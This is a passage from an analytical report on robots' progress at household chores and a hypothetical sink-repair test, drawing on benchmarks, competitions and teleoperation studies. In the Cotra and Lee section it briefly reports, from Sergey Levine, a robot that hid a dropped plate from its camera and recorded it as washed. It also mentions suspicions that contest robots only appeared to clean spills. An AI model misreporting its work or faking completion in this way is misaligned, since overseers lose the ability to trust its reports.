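It fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, trained on images and text but without broad training on robot data, on the same chores. That model never finished a chore and averaged 9% progress. Nine hours of data were enough for a new chore only because the main model had already learned a great deal about moving things. Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to measure machines by how fast they acquire new skills, and on that measure the broad training helped greatly, though a person can still learn the trick with the dog bag after watching it once.

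A later claim covers one of the gaps. According to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel an orange with its hands alone in April 2026, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence. The robot also opened a lock 25% faster and turned a sock 30% faster. These are the company's own figures, and they measure speed, not reliability.

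Holson's second set of tasks includes driving a nail flush with a hammer, putting a cover on a duvet and taking the trash out to the curb. It also requires a robot to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue, because commenters suspected that some robots in the first round were waving the sponge around without cleaning much. A plumbing test would need the same kind of rule, since a robot can turn a nut convincingly without sealing the joint.

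### Epoch AI's grades

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a review of how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks. For each task, the reviewers considered the best robot available, humanoid or not, and gave one of five grades based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
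| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash; connecting cables inside a PC case; inserting small objects such as keys |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of it fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do it for real, within a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting people inside buildings |
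| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater navigation |

No household chore got beyond the middle grade. Laundry and tidying came closest. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person on simple items, at least ten times as long on jeans, and about twenty times on an inside-out T-shirt. In the bedroom, another of its models put clothes in the laundry basket, put things away and made the bed, though it often failed on the first try.

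Kitchen cleaning consisted of loading the dishwasher, washing and storing items, and wiping the surfaces. No robot could do all three. A humanoid from the company Figure loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the machine, but it handled only the larger items, not forks or knives. Robot arms from Physical Intelligence cleaned a greasy pan and wiped counters.

Cooking got the lowest grade partly because Epoch AI set a demanding test. The robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, and one pair of robot arms cooked meat for professional chefs after people had peeled and cut the ingredients. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and robots were still far from meeting Marcus's standard of a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

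Furniture assembly is more relevant to plumbing because it involves threaded parts and tools. In the best attempt, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held shelf planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip.

Connecting cables inside a PC case resembles working under a sink, since the space is cramped and the robot's arm blocks the view. No robot had attempted the whole task. One system, working in an open space, inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag.

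Results on small objects vary widely even within one task. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time in a messier version after 3,000.

### Where the 88% failure rate comes from

In the spring of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a much lower success rate from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best team on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark fully completed 12.4% of its tasks, so about 88% of attempts failed. On RLBench, a benchmark of shorter and simpler tasks, the top method averaged 89.4%.

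RLBench and BEHAVIOR are both simulations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that BEHAVIOR runs in a simulator called OmniGibson. Its simulated robot has two arms with simple grippers, a jointed torso and a base that can move in any direction. The robot completes a task only if every condition in a list is true at the end. Otherwise it earns partial credit, called a Q-score, equal to the fraction of conditions it met. Partial credit could overstate how well a robot did a plumbing task, since a robot that met eleven of twelve conditions would score 0.92 even if the joint leaked.

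The 12.4% figure is also out of date. It probably comes from BEHAVIOR's 2025 contest, which had 50 tasks. The 2026 edition kept those and added 50 more, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports complete success in 454 of 1,000 attempts, or 45.4%, with at least one success on 88 of the 100 tasks. The contests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer system succeeded more than three times as often despite having more tasks and less time.

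That result comes from the public version of the test, which teams run themselves. The official ranking uses a private version. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), from the second-place team, reports public and private scores separately. A system can do better on cases its developers could study, so 45.4% may somewhat overstate the system's ability.

A single model succeeded 27.2% of the time, using several models raised this to 40.6%, and the complete system reached 45.4%. The second-placed team also fine-tuned its system for groups of tasks and used different routes for different skills. This is a good way to win a contest, but it moves a little towards the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues worried about. Every team also had 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, so BEHAVIOR does not test whether a robot can do a chore it has never practised.

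Even in a simulator, a single run is a poor guide to how well a system does a task. *RoboHarness* (2026) reports one system's results on ten BEHAVIOR tasks, with five attempts at each. The system picked up trash perfectly all five times and scored zero all five times at canning meat. It turned on the radio in three of five attempts, succeeding on the first and failing on the second.

We also can't treat 45.4%, a result from simulation, as the success rate in a real kitchen. Epoch AI notes that skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably for navigation than for manipulation, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

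### The home event in Beijing

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, used real rooms and real laundry. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), the games had 666 teams and 51 events, 21 of which imitated work in places such as hotels, factories and homes.

The home event was new that year. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that 38 teams competed in a smart apartment for up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes in the bedroom, and 125 for washing laundry and hanging it up. At some point a voice prompt interrupted the robot, which had to stop, bring in a parcel and return to its chores. Robots lost points for collisions and dropped objects. They had 30 minutes, according to *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练 记者探营* (Wang, Gao and colleagues,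 2026).

If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points. A flawless remote-controlled run would earn 150 points, the same as an autonomous run that completed half the work, so we can't judge a team's AI from its score alone. *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, reports that robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the home, restaurant and shop events fully autonomously.

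Galbot's founder, Wang He, told China Youth Daily that his robots still could not start work in someone's home the next day because they had collected data on the contest scene beforehand, within a set period (Yin, 2026, *机器人加速“进化”迈向人类生活*). In an ordinary home, he said, they would have to work out afresh whether the thing on the bed was a dress or a pair of jeans, and gathering the data for that might take more time and effort than a person would need to do the chore. He was also proud that the robots had coped with clothes scattered at random on the bed. On a visit before the games, Wang, Gao and colleagues saw that other teams had practised in mock-ups of the contest rooms.

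In *机器人进家门？*, a commentary published a month later, Chen Cong (2026) writes that robots scratched the casings of a wardrobe and a washing machine, and that one pulled off a door handle. Chen gives no source and doesn't name any teams. The story is believable, since the rules penalized collisions, but it can't support an estimate of how often household robots break things.

After the games, the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to drying, folding and ironing them. Galbot's win is consistent with this. Its robots did a large part of the process, taking clothes out of a washing machine, folding them and putting them in a wardrobe, but a gold medal only shows which team did best, not how often its robot would succeed.

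Other events went beyond what Epoch AI had found in February. Its reviewers had seen robots do little with kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. In the restaurant event, robots put food in a microwave and set the timer to five minutes, losing points if they were more than a minute off. A separate contest for robotic hands included driving screws, assembling parts with power tools and connecting flexible cables. These were the tasks in the games most like tightening a nut on a pipe, though none involved lying in a cupboard or making a watertight seal.

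Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, describes a contest that more closely matches the task of shutting a household valve. At a working fire station, robots had half an hour to identify two hazardous substances, find and shut three randomly chosen valves of different types, and put out a fire. Of the 12 teams that competed that day, three finished. One well-known team's robot completed only one of the three tasks. Rain and changing light confused the cameras, and some teams used VR headsets to adjust their robots remotely shortly before their runs. We don't know how many of the failures happened at the valves, so we can't treat the 25% completion rate as a success rate for valve-turning. An outdoor valve at a fire station is also probably easier to reach than a household valve behind cleaning supplies.

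### What a video can't show about transfer

An uncut video of a robot folding a shirt with no operator shows only that this robot could fold that shirt on that table. Holson told Scientific American that even the Physical Intelligence results, which he found incredibly impressive, might not hold with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. Each step towards generality seemed to him to need about ten times as much data.

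A video sometimes hints at how a robot was trained. Epoch AI noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that same lock, since it would have had to look at an unfamiliar one. The video does show a robot opening a door, but the robot may have solved an easier problem than viewers assume.

Transfer also comes in degrees. Robots now do well in the mildest case, a familiar object in a new position. At a trade fair in Beijing in August 2026, staff moved the bread, the kettle and the cups while a Galbot robot was making breakfast. Dai and Zhang (2026), in *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房”*, report that the robot stopped, found the objects again and carried on. It therefore cannot have been replaying a fixed movement. The demonstration does not show whether it could have used a different toaster.

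Physical Intelligence has the best evidence that robots can do household tasks in homes where they have not trained. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. The bedroom-tidying model trained on data from around 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained in those homes.

An object's condition can matter as much as its type. Epoch AI found no tests comparing a nearly full dishwasher with a nearly empty one, or dried food with fresh. Such differences are common in plumbing. A slip nut fitted last year may look the same to a camera as one that has sat in limescale since the 1980s, but the old nut may need a wrench and more time, while the new one turns by hand.

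Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told an industry audience much the same thing, though he has little reason to exaggerate the problem. He said that with enough data, success rates in controlled settings can approach 100%, but they may fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

### The sink job against the record

None of the 14 tasks in Epoch AI's review is pipe repair. The only pipes in the review are underwater, where autonomous vehicles film them for inspection. That task requires navigation and a camera but, by Epoch AI's definition, not manipulation. A robot that inspects pipes could help find a fault, but inspection involves none of the work of replacing a trap.

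We can still match the steps of the sink job to the nearest tasks somebody has tried. In the table, "none" marks a step with no close counterpart in Holson's chores, Epoch AI's tasks or the Beijing home, restaurant, hand and firefighting events.

| Step | Nearest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the leak | None | |
| 2. Shut the valve | Three valves in the firefighting event | 3 of 12 teams finished the full challenge |
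| 3. Clear the cupboard | Tidying a bedroom | Works in new homes, often not at the first try |
| 4. Place a bucket | Tidying a bedroom | As above |
| 5. Loosen the nuts | Turning a key | About five times slower than a person; no evidence with other locks |
| 6. Remove the trap | Unplugging cables from the front of a computer | A robot has done it, in the open |
| 7. Inspect it | None | |
| 8. Choose a matching part | None | |
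| 9. Fit it | Inserting rigid connectors | 100% success in the open; nobody had tried the full task inside a PC case |
| 10. Tighten it without crossing the threads | Driving screws in the robotic-hand contest | Teams competed, but a medal gives no success rate |
| 11. Reopen the valve | None: the firefighting robots only shut valves | |
| 12. Run water and check | None | |

None of the four diagnosis steps has a counterpart in these tests. This may reflect the test designers' aims more than the robots' abilities. The designers want to measure how well robots use their hands, so they tell the robot what is wrong and what to do about it. A chatbot might well be able to diagnose the fault, but these trials did not ask a robot to find one by handling things.

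The matches are loose, and counting them makes the job look easier than it is, because a robot has to complete all twelve steps in a row. If it has the same success rate p at each step, the steps are independent, and it gets one try at each, it finishes the job with probability p¹². At 95% per step, the rate Physical Intelligence reported for folding T-shirts, the robot would finish 54% of its jobs. At 52%, it would finish about one in 2,500. To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to succeed at each step 99.1% of the time.

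A robot that can retry failed steps finishes far more jobs. If it notices every failure and can try each step once more, a 95% success rate per try becomes 99.75% per step, and it would finish 97% of its jobs. This is why Fung wants testers to ask whether a robot can notice its own mistake and recover without help. Under a sink, though, some mistakes rule out a second try, such as snapping off a valve, and others are hard to notice, such as cross-threading a nut.

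## Whether bodies or control software hold robots back

A robot that can't loosen a nut may have poor control software or a poor hand. We have to know which before we can conclude much from a failed plumbing test.

### Lending the robot a human mind

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in place of its software, is close to a natural experiment on whether bodies or software hold robots back. If the person can do a job that the software couldn't do with the same body, the body was good enough and the software was the problem.

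Testers of the sink job could have a plumber operate the robot remotely before it tries the repair alone. The earlier illustrative numbers were a 30% chance that AGI exists and a 5% chance that a narrow robot passes. If the plumber succeeds, an AGI using the same body might have a 90% chance of passing, so a failure by the robot alone would lower the probability of AGI from 30% to 4%. If the plumber fails, an AGI's chance of passing might be only 10% and a narrow robot's 1%, so the robot's own failure would lower the probability of AGI only to 28%.

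A failure by the operator is harder to interpret, because the interface may have caused it. The camera may be poor, the arm may lag, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people used three interfaces for the same length of time on tasks such as playing Jenga and unplugging a USB stick. They completed 481 successful runs when they guided the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 with the other two systems. Teleoperation therefore shows the minimum a body can do, and a better interface may raise that minimum.

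*RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and software controlling the same pair of simulated arms. The tasks, such as catching a ball as it leaves a ramp or turning off the heat before milk boils over, involved things that move or change. Twelve people with a background in robotics steered the arms by keyboard and succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, while the best robot foundation model succeeded in 14%. When people moved the objects with a mouse instead of the arms, their success rate rose to 77.1%.

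People did 27 percentage points worse when they worked through simulated arms and a keyboard, and software controlling the arms did another 36 points worse. These gaps are only a rough measure of the separate effects of the arms and the software, partly because people without the arms had only one camera view, and simulated arms never wear out. Even so, the software did much less with those arms than a person could with a keyboard.

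### What operators have done in homes

The best-known household example comes from Stanford students. *Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) described a robot with two arms, simple grippers and a wheeled base. The parts cost $32,000 including the operator's controls and a laptop, and would cost roughly $20,000 without them. The operator stood behind the robot, strapped to it at the waist, and moved a second pair of arms whose movements the robot's own arms copied. They pushed the base along by walking.

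Operators used it to cook a three-course meal, do laundry and clean a public bathroom. They also used it to crack eggs, mince garlic and zip up a jacket, even though its grippers had no fingers or sense of touch. Two years later, Epoch AI still gave autonomous cooking its lowest grade. This is good evidence that control was the larger problem for ordinary chores, since a cheap body could already do them with a person operating it.

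People learned to operate the robot quickly. Eight graduate students who had never used it tried two chores five times each. Their average time fell from 46 to 28 seconds for wiping up spilled wine, and from 75 to 36 seconds for putting a pot in a cabinet. When the robot worked alone, after training on 20 to 50 demonstrations per task, it wiped up the wine in 95% of attempts but cooked a shrimp properly in two of five.

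The robot's body had limits that no operator could overcome. Each arm could lift 750 grams, less than many pipe wrenches weigh, and could miss its target position by 5 to 8 millimetres. The arms couldn't reach lower than 65 centimetres from the floor, which made low cabinets and ovens difficult. The trap under a kitchen sink usually hangs below that height, so the robot could not have reached it. Mounting the arms on a lift would fix the reach problem without any progress in AI.

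People have also operated robots at home with much less control over them. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation* (2026), users with quadriplegia steered a robot with electrical signals from their muscles. When software handled some of the navigation and alignment, fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 30% less time on average. The software sometimes hindered users, and in one trial a detection error contributed to a delay of more than a minute.

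*Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a tradesman's work. On a building site, two people operated a Unitree G1 humanoid through a headset and foot pedals. They got it to carry a tool to a bin in all 20 attempts, but this took 72 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds by hand. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller succeeded in 80% of attempts and took about three times as long as by hand. The failures came mainly from a poor grip on the roller, and the motors overheated in long sessions.

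Slowness may explain why remote-controlled robots are still rare, even though many people would operate them for low pay. (Some home robots on sale come with remote helpers.) An operator who earns $3 an hour but takes 18 times as long costs as much per task as a local worker earning $54 an hour, not counting the robot. The shortage of remote operating jobs is some evidence that robot bodies or control interfaces aren't good enough yet, but it doesn't show which.

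### What a hand has to feel

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to light pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

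Brooks's main argument is that machines lack touch data to learn from, because we have no good way to record touch, store it and play it back. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models, by contrast, all learned from data that engineers already knew how to record and prepare, thanks to the telephone, the camera and writing. He thinks companies such as Figure and Tesla are making a costly mistake by training humanoids mainly on video of people's hands, because video doesn't record forces.

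The evidence from Holson's chores and the match experiment is mixed. Brooks cited the chores as examples of what humanoids would have to do, and within months Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of them with grippers. But the gripper could not manage the orange until the company gave it a tool. In the match experiment, the woman did light the match. Her brain made up for the lost feeling with extra time and attempts, but she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. Poor touch might make a very capable AI slow at plumbing without making it fail, except where one wrong push breaks something.

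Building a better robot hand is hard because many parts have to fit into a small space. Most of the muscles that close our fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. A designer can copy this with cables, which stretch and wear, or put small motors in the hand. Halving a motor's size in every direction cuts its turning force to roughly an eighth. Gears can restore the force, but they add slack and friction, and the friction masks the light contact forces that the robot needs to detect. The wiring has to bend with every joint, and the touch sensors are on the surfaces that get knocked, wet and dirty.

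Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, which is why factories still mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups. Jan Liphardt, who runs the robot software company OpenMind, told Koetsier in *Robots won't do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt* that the average time between failures had only just risen from dozens of hours to thousands. He considered the problem of how a robot washes its hands completely unsolved. Physical Intelligence's robot did wash peanut butter off its gripper, but a gripper has far fewer crevices than a hand with fingers.

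### Skill between the brain and the fingers

A result from July 2026 complicates the question of whether robots are limited by their bodies or their control software. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-fingered hand with 22 independently moving joints on seven tasks, including using a screwdriver and replacing a light bulb. The usual method makes the robot's fingers copy the operator's. The best system using this method succeeded in 5.7% of attempts, and objects kept slipping or falling.

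They then kept the same hand but had the operator show where the fingertips and the object should end up, while a controller trained in simulation computed the pushes and regrips needed to get there. Success rose to 75.2%.

The hand and the human mind had both been good enough, but the operator lacked something like reflexes, the constant small corrections that stop an object from slipping. "Control" therefore covers at least two abilities, deciding what to do and keeping hold of things while doing it. A plumber wearing a headset can decide what to do but can't easily make the small corrections needed to keep hold of things.

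An AI agent (here, a model that plans a task and calls on other programs to carry it out) can have the same difficulty. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent picking up fruit with a two-handed robot did everything itself except the grasp. It handed that to a separately trained program, because a hand with so many joints is hard to coordinate through a series of discrete commands. Working alone, the agent still needed much improvement on such tasks. A machine could therefore reason very well about a leaking sink and still be unable to handle the parts needed to fix it.

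Touch can also improve control indirectly, through the demonstrations that robots learn from. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, asked people to use a robot finger to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, without looking. Everyone could feel the overall force through the controls, but without feeling at the fingertip they overshot, reversed or pressed at random. A pad of 32 tiny inflating domes, which reproduced the pattern of contact on the robot's finger, made their movements steadier and closer to those of a bare finger. A robot foundation model trained on demonstrations with this feedback succeeded more often, and moved faster and more like a person, than one trained without it. Better hardware for the people giving the demonstrations therefore improved the robot's control software, so some of what looks like a control problem may begin with the lack of touch.

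### Cotra and Lee on bodies and brains

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" hold humanoid robots back. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, leans towards brains. She argued that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, yet the robots aren't very useful. She thinks cognition was also the larger bottleneck for self-driving cars. If software became good enough to run today's robots, it would already have many bodies to use.

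She acknowledged that she might be wrong about hands. She would want to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which production might bring down. If not, engineers don't yet know how to build one.

Some robot errors clearly support her side. In The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine*, the co-founder of Physical Intelligence described a robot that was putting away kitchen utensils. When it couldn't open the drawer, it opened the oven next to it and started putting the utensils there. Another robot dropped a plate on the floor, moved so that the plate was out of sight, and recorded it as washed. The gripper may be why the first robot couldn't open the drawer, but better hands would not have stopped it from putting utensils in the oven.

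Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagreed, partly because the human hand has far more touch sensors and finer movement than the hands of any humanoid on sale. He also contrasted a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days with a human body that works for decades. He argued that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying, however clever it was. Six years earlier, he had seen a simple delivery robot work well and expected such machines to be everywhere soon. They still weren't, though he knew of no hardware breakthrough they had needed.

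Lee's point about upkeep explains why few robots are at work, but not why they fail in laboratories, since a robot that often breaks down can still repair a sink between breakdowns. For a test of AGI that allows any body at any price, only his argument about dexterity matters. He also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though we might first have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

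Battery life is a similar case. Mobile ALOHA could run for 12 hours because its wheeled base carried a 14-kilogram battery, which also stopped it from tipping over. A walking robot's legs have to support the weight of its battery. If the robot took three times as long as a person, like the robot with the paint roller, a half-hour repair would take an hour and a half, close to the limit Lee mentioned. If it took 18 times as long, the repair would take nine hours. But the robot could recharge from a kitchen socket, so a flat battery would delay the repair rather than prevent it.

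### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, blames a shortage of training data for robots improving much more slowly than language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

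Robots need training video matched to the exact movements of every motor, and people produce most of it by controlling robots remotely. In *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), a UC Berkeley News interview published by The Robot Report, Goldberg said that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data. He named plumbers among the workers whose hand skills had been especially hard for robots to master.

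Other estimates of the gap differ widely:

- *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts tokens, the small units into which models divide their data. A large shared collection of robot data had about 1/200,000 as many as the text used for a large language model.
- Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimated 100 million hours of reading for a language model. Nvidia's open-source robot model had trained on 40,000 hours, so the ratio is 2,500 to one.
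- *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data for leading systems, or about one to two years of continuous recording.

None of these ratios measures how much data a robot needs. After its broad training, Physical Intelligence's model learned most of Holson's chores from less than nine hours of new recordings per chore. Data from other tasks also helped Mobile ALOHA. Adding 825 old recordings, made with arms fixed to a table, raised its success at rinsing a pan from 0% to 80%, although none of the recordings showed that task.

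The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to close the gap with arithmetic. It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens and assumes that a robot records ten per second. One robot would need about 6,300 years without a pause, which the essay raises to 70,000 to allow for downtime and useless recordings. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years. The essay then divides by ten for simulation and by ten again for video of people:

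70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

The last two divisions shorten the time too much. Ten years of simulation and ten of human video for every robot year make 21 years of data, not 100. By that count the fleet would need 3.3 years, still far less than 100,000. The essay estimates the cost at about a billion dollars and says the plan depends on the recordings being varied and on simulation and human video teaching the robot different things.

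Goldberg accepted that simulation works for walking and backflips but thought it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The controller that raised success with the 22-joint hand to 75.2% is a good counterexample, since it trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a real hand without further training. Its training began under weak gravity, and its trainers randomly froze some of the hand's joints so that it couldn't rely on perfect motors. But it needed a separate controller for each object, and motion-capture cameras had to track both the object and the operator's hand, which would be difficult inside a cupboard because the cameras would have a poor view.

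**Human video.** Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from flat images. *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026) started from human demonstrations and also estimated the forces between hand and object. Including the forces raised average success from 34.7% to 46.5%, and robots then did four tasks with no training data from a real robot. This supports Brooks's view that movement alone leaves out something important, but it also suggests that software can recover part of what is missing. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) found that forces were smoother and more accurate when people demonstrated tasks with their own hands than when they teleoperated a robot.

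Goldberg prefers to use conventional engineering to make robots useful at one job, then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots that sort packages. That is 22 times the largest dataset in his comparison, but it has not produced a robot that can do laundry. Levine explained why with the example of a car-welding robot, which would learn little except welding from a million more welds. Homes offer much more variety, but a robot has to be safer and more capable before people will let it in.

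Broad training helps robot foundation models with new tasks, but even a small change of equipment can undo some of the benefit of training on a particular job. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm trained on 120 teleoperated demonstrations inserted a pipe successfully 93.3% of the time. The same software was less reliable on a second arm of the same model, probably because of small differences in calibration and set-up. Fifty extra demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes, helped a related system recover. Each robot in a fleet of 1,000 might need a little of this retraining.

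Goldberg also said in September 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb, but Mobile ALOHA had already lifted a wine glass to wipe under it in 2024. By July 2026, after 50 demonstrations, the 22-joint hand had screwed in a bulb without an operator, though in only 7 of 15 attempts. The data gap has not stopped progress on individual tasks. It matters more for transferring skills to new settings, because nobody can record demonstrations at every sink.

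### Which explanation fits which step

Of these trials, screwing in a light bulb is the most similar to tightening a nut, since both involve threads. The robot tried to line up the bulb with the socket in 12 attempts and succeeded in 8. It then screwed in the bulb in 7 of those 8. Starting the thread was harder than turning it, as it is with a slip nut.

The table is a judgement based on these trials, and it assumes a robot that can reach into the cupboard.

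| Steps of the sink job | What is mainly missing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8 and 12: find the leak, inspect the trap, choose a part, check the repair | Control | These steps depend on judgement, and a camera on a thin arm could see most of what matters |
| 3 and 4: clear the cupboard, place a bucket | Control | Operators have done similar chores with simple grippers |
| 6 and 9: remove the old trap, fit the new one | Control, especially transfer | A robot can insert a pipe it has practised with, but the parts here are unfamiliar |
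| 2 and 11: shut and reopen the valve | Both | The robot must feel how much force an old valve will take |
| 5: loosen the nuts | Both | A stuck nut needs a strong grip, and the robot has to notice when the pipe starts to twist too |
| 10: tighten without crossing the threads | Both | The hand covers the nut, so the robot has to feel whether the thread has caught |

Control software alone could explain failure at eight of the twelve steps. The other four involve force and touch, and they include three of the five steps where a mistake could flood the kitchen. Judges of a plumbing test should therefore record where the robot failed. Failure to clear the bottles out of the cupboard can fairly be blamed on its AI. But if the robot snaps a corroded valve, the judges would have to let a plumber operate it on another old valve before they could blame the AI.

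## How reliably robots work in factories, warehouses and homes

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of their attempts at Holson's chores, a rate that was impressive for research but far too low for a business. A robot doing paid work has to repeat its task thousands of times, and somebody has to deal with each failure. Records of paid work can therefore show a kind of reliability that laboratory trials can't. But these records are biased, because companies choose which jobs to give their robots and usually start with the easy ones.

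### Robot arms in warehouses

The most reliable robots that handle varied objects work in warehouses, and they aren't humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to the item, so it can handle a bottle or a bag of Skittles. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people. Epoch AI interviewed roboticists and concluded that reliability in such warehouses is over 99%, possibly 99.9%.

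That estimate comes from expert opinion rather than a published count. A 99% reliable robot fails 100 times in 10,000 picks, ten times as often as a 99.9% reliable one.

People also make the robots' work easier. Vulcan operates in an area people stay out of, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start unloading. Calling for help is sensible, but it is much more practical in a warehouse with staff nearby than in a house where the owner has gone to work.

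### Towels, connectors and seat belts

DYNA Robotics has one of the longest records of a robot handling soft objects. Its robot, a pair of arms rather than a humanoid, folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run without human intervention. It succeeded 99.4% of the time and worked at about 60% of human speed. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients of a laundry, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check.

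The napkin run lasted a day with no interventions. By the same rule of three that applied to the plumbing tests (3 ÷ 24 hours), that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one intervention every eight hours. The towel count covers a much longer period, but 99% acceptance still means about 2,000 rejected towels. At the napkin speed, a single robot would have needed almost eight months of continuous work to fold all the towels. DYNA must have used several robots or folded towels faster, and without knowing which, we can't work out how often each robot failed or stopped.

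The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids for a job closer to plumbing, plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. That would be an advance on the laboratory tests described earlier, in which robots had such success only with rigid connectors. But the figure is CATL's own, and its factory can present every pack in the same position with the same sockets. A plumber fitting a trap has to work with existing pipes, which vary from home to home.

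Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment analysis, reports two more results from Chinese factories. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time. The G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and cut the time for each seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. These figures are roughly consistent, since eight hours at 12.9 seconds per task allows about 2,230 tasks. By the rule of three, the G2's failure rate on that task was probably below 0.13%. This is very good, but the trial covered only one movement at one workstation on one day.

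### What Figure's robots did at BMW

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After an initial test in 2024, BMW Group said it had no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any there. Two Figure 02 robots later spent 11 months at the plant. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional industrial robot welded them, according to Assembly Magazine.

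Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded, over 1,250 hours of running time and ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. That works out to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car.

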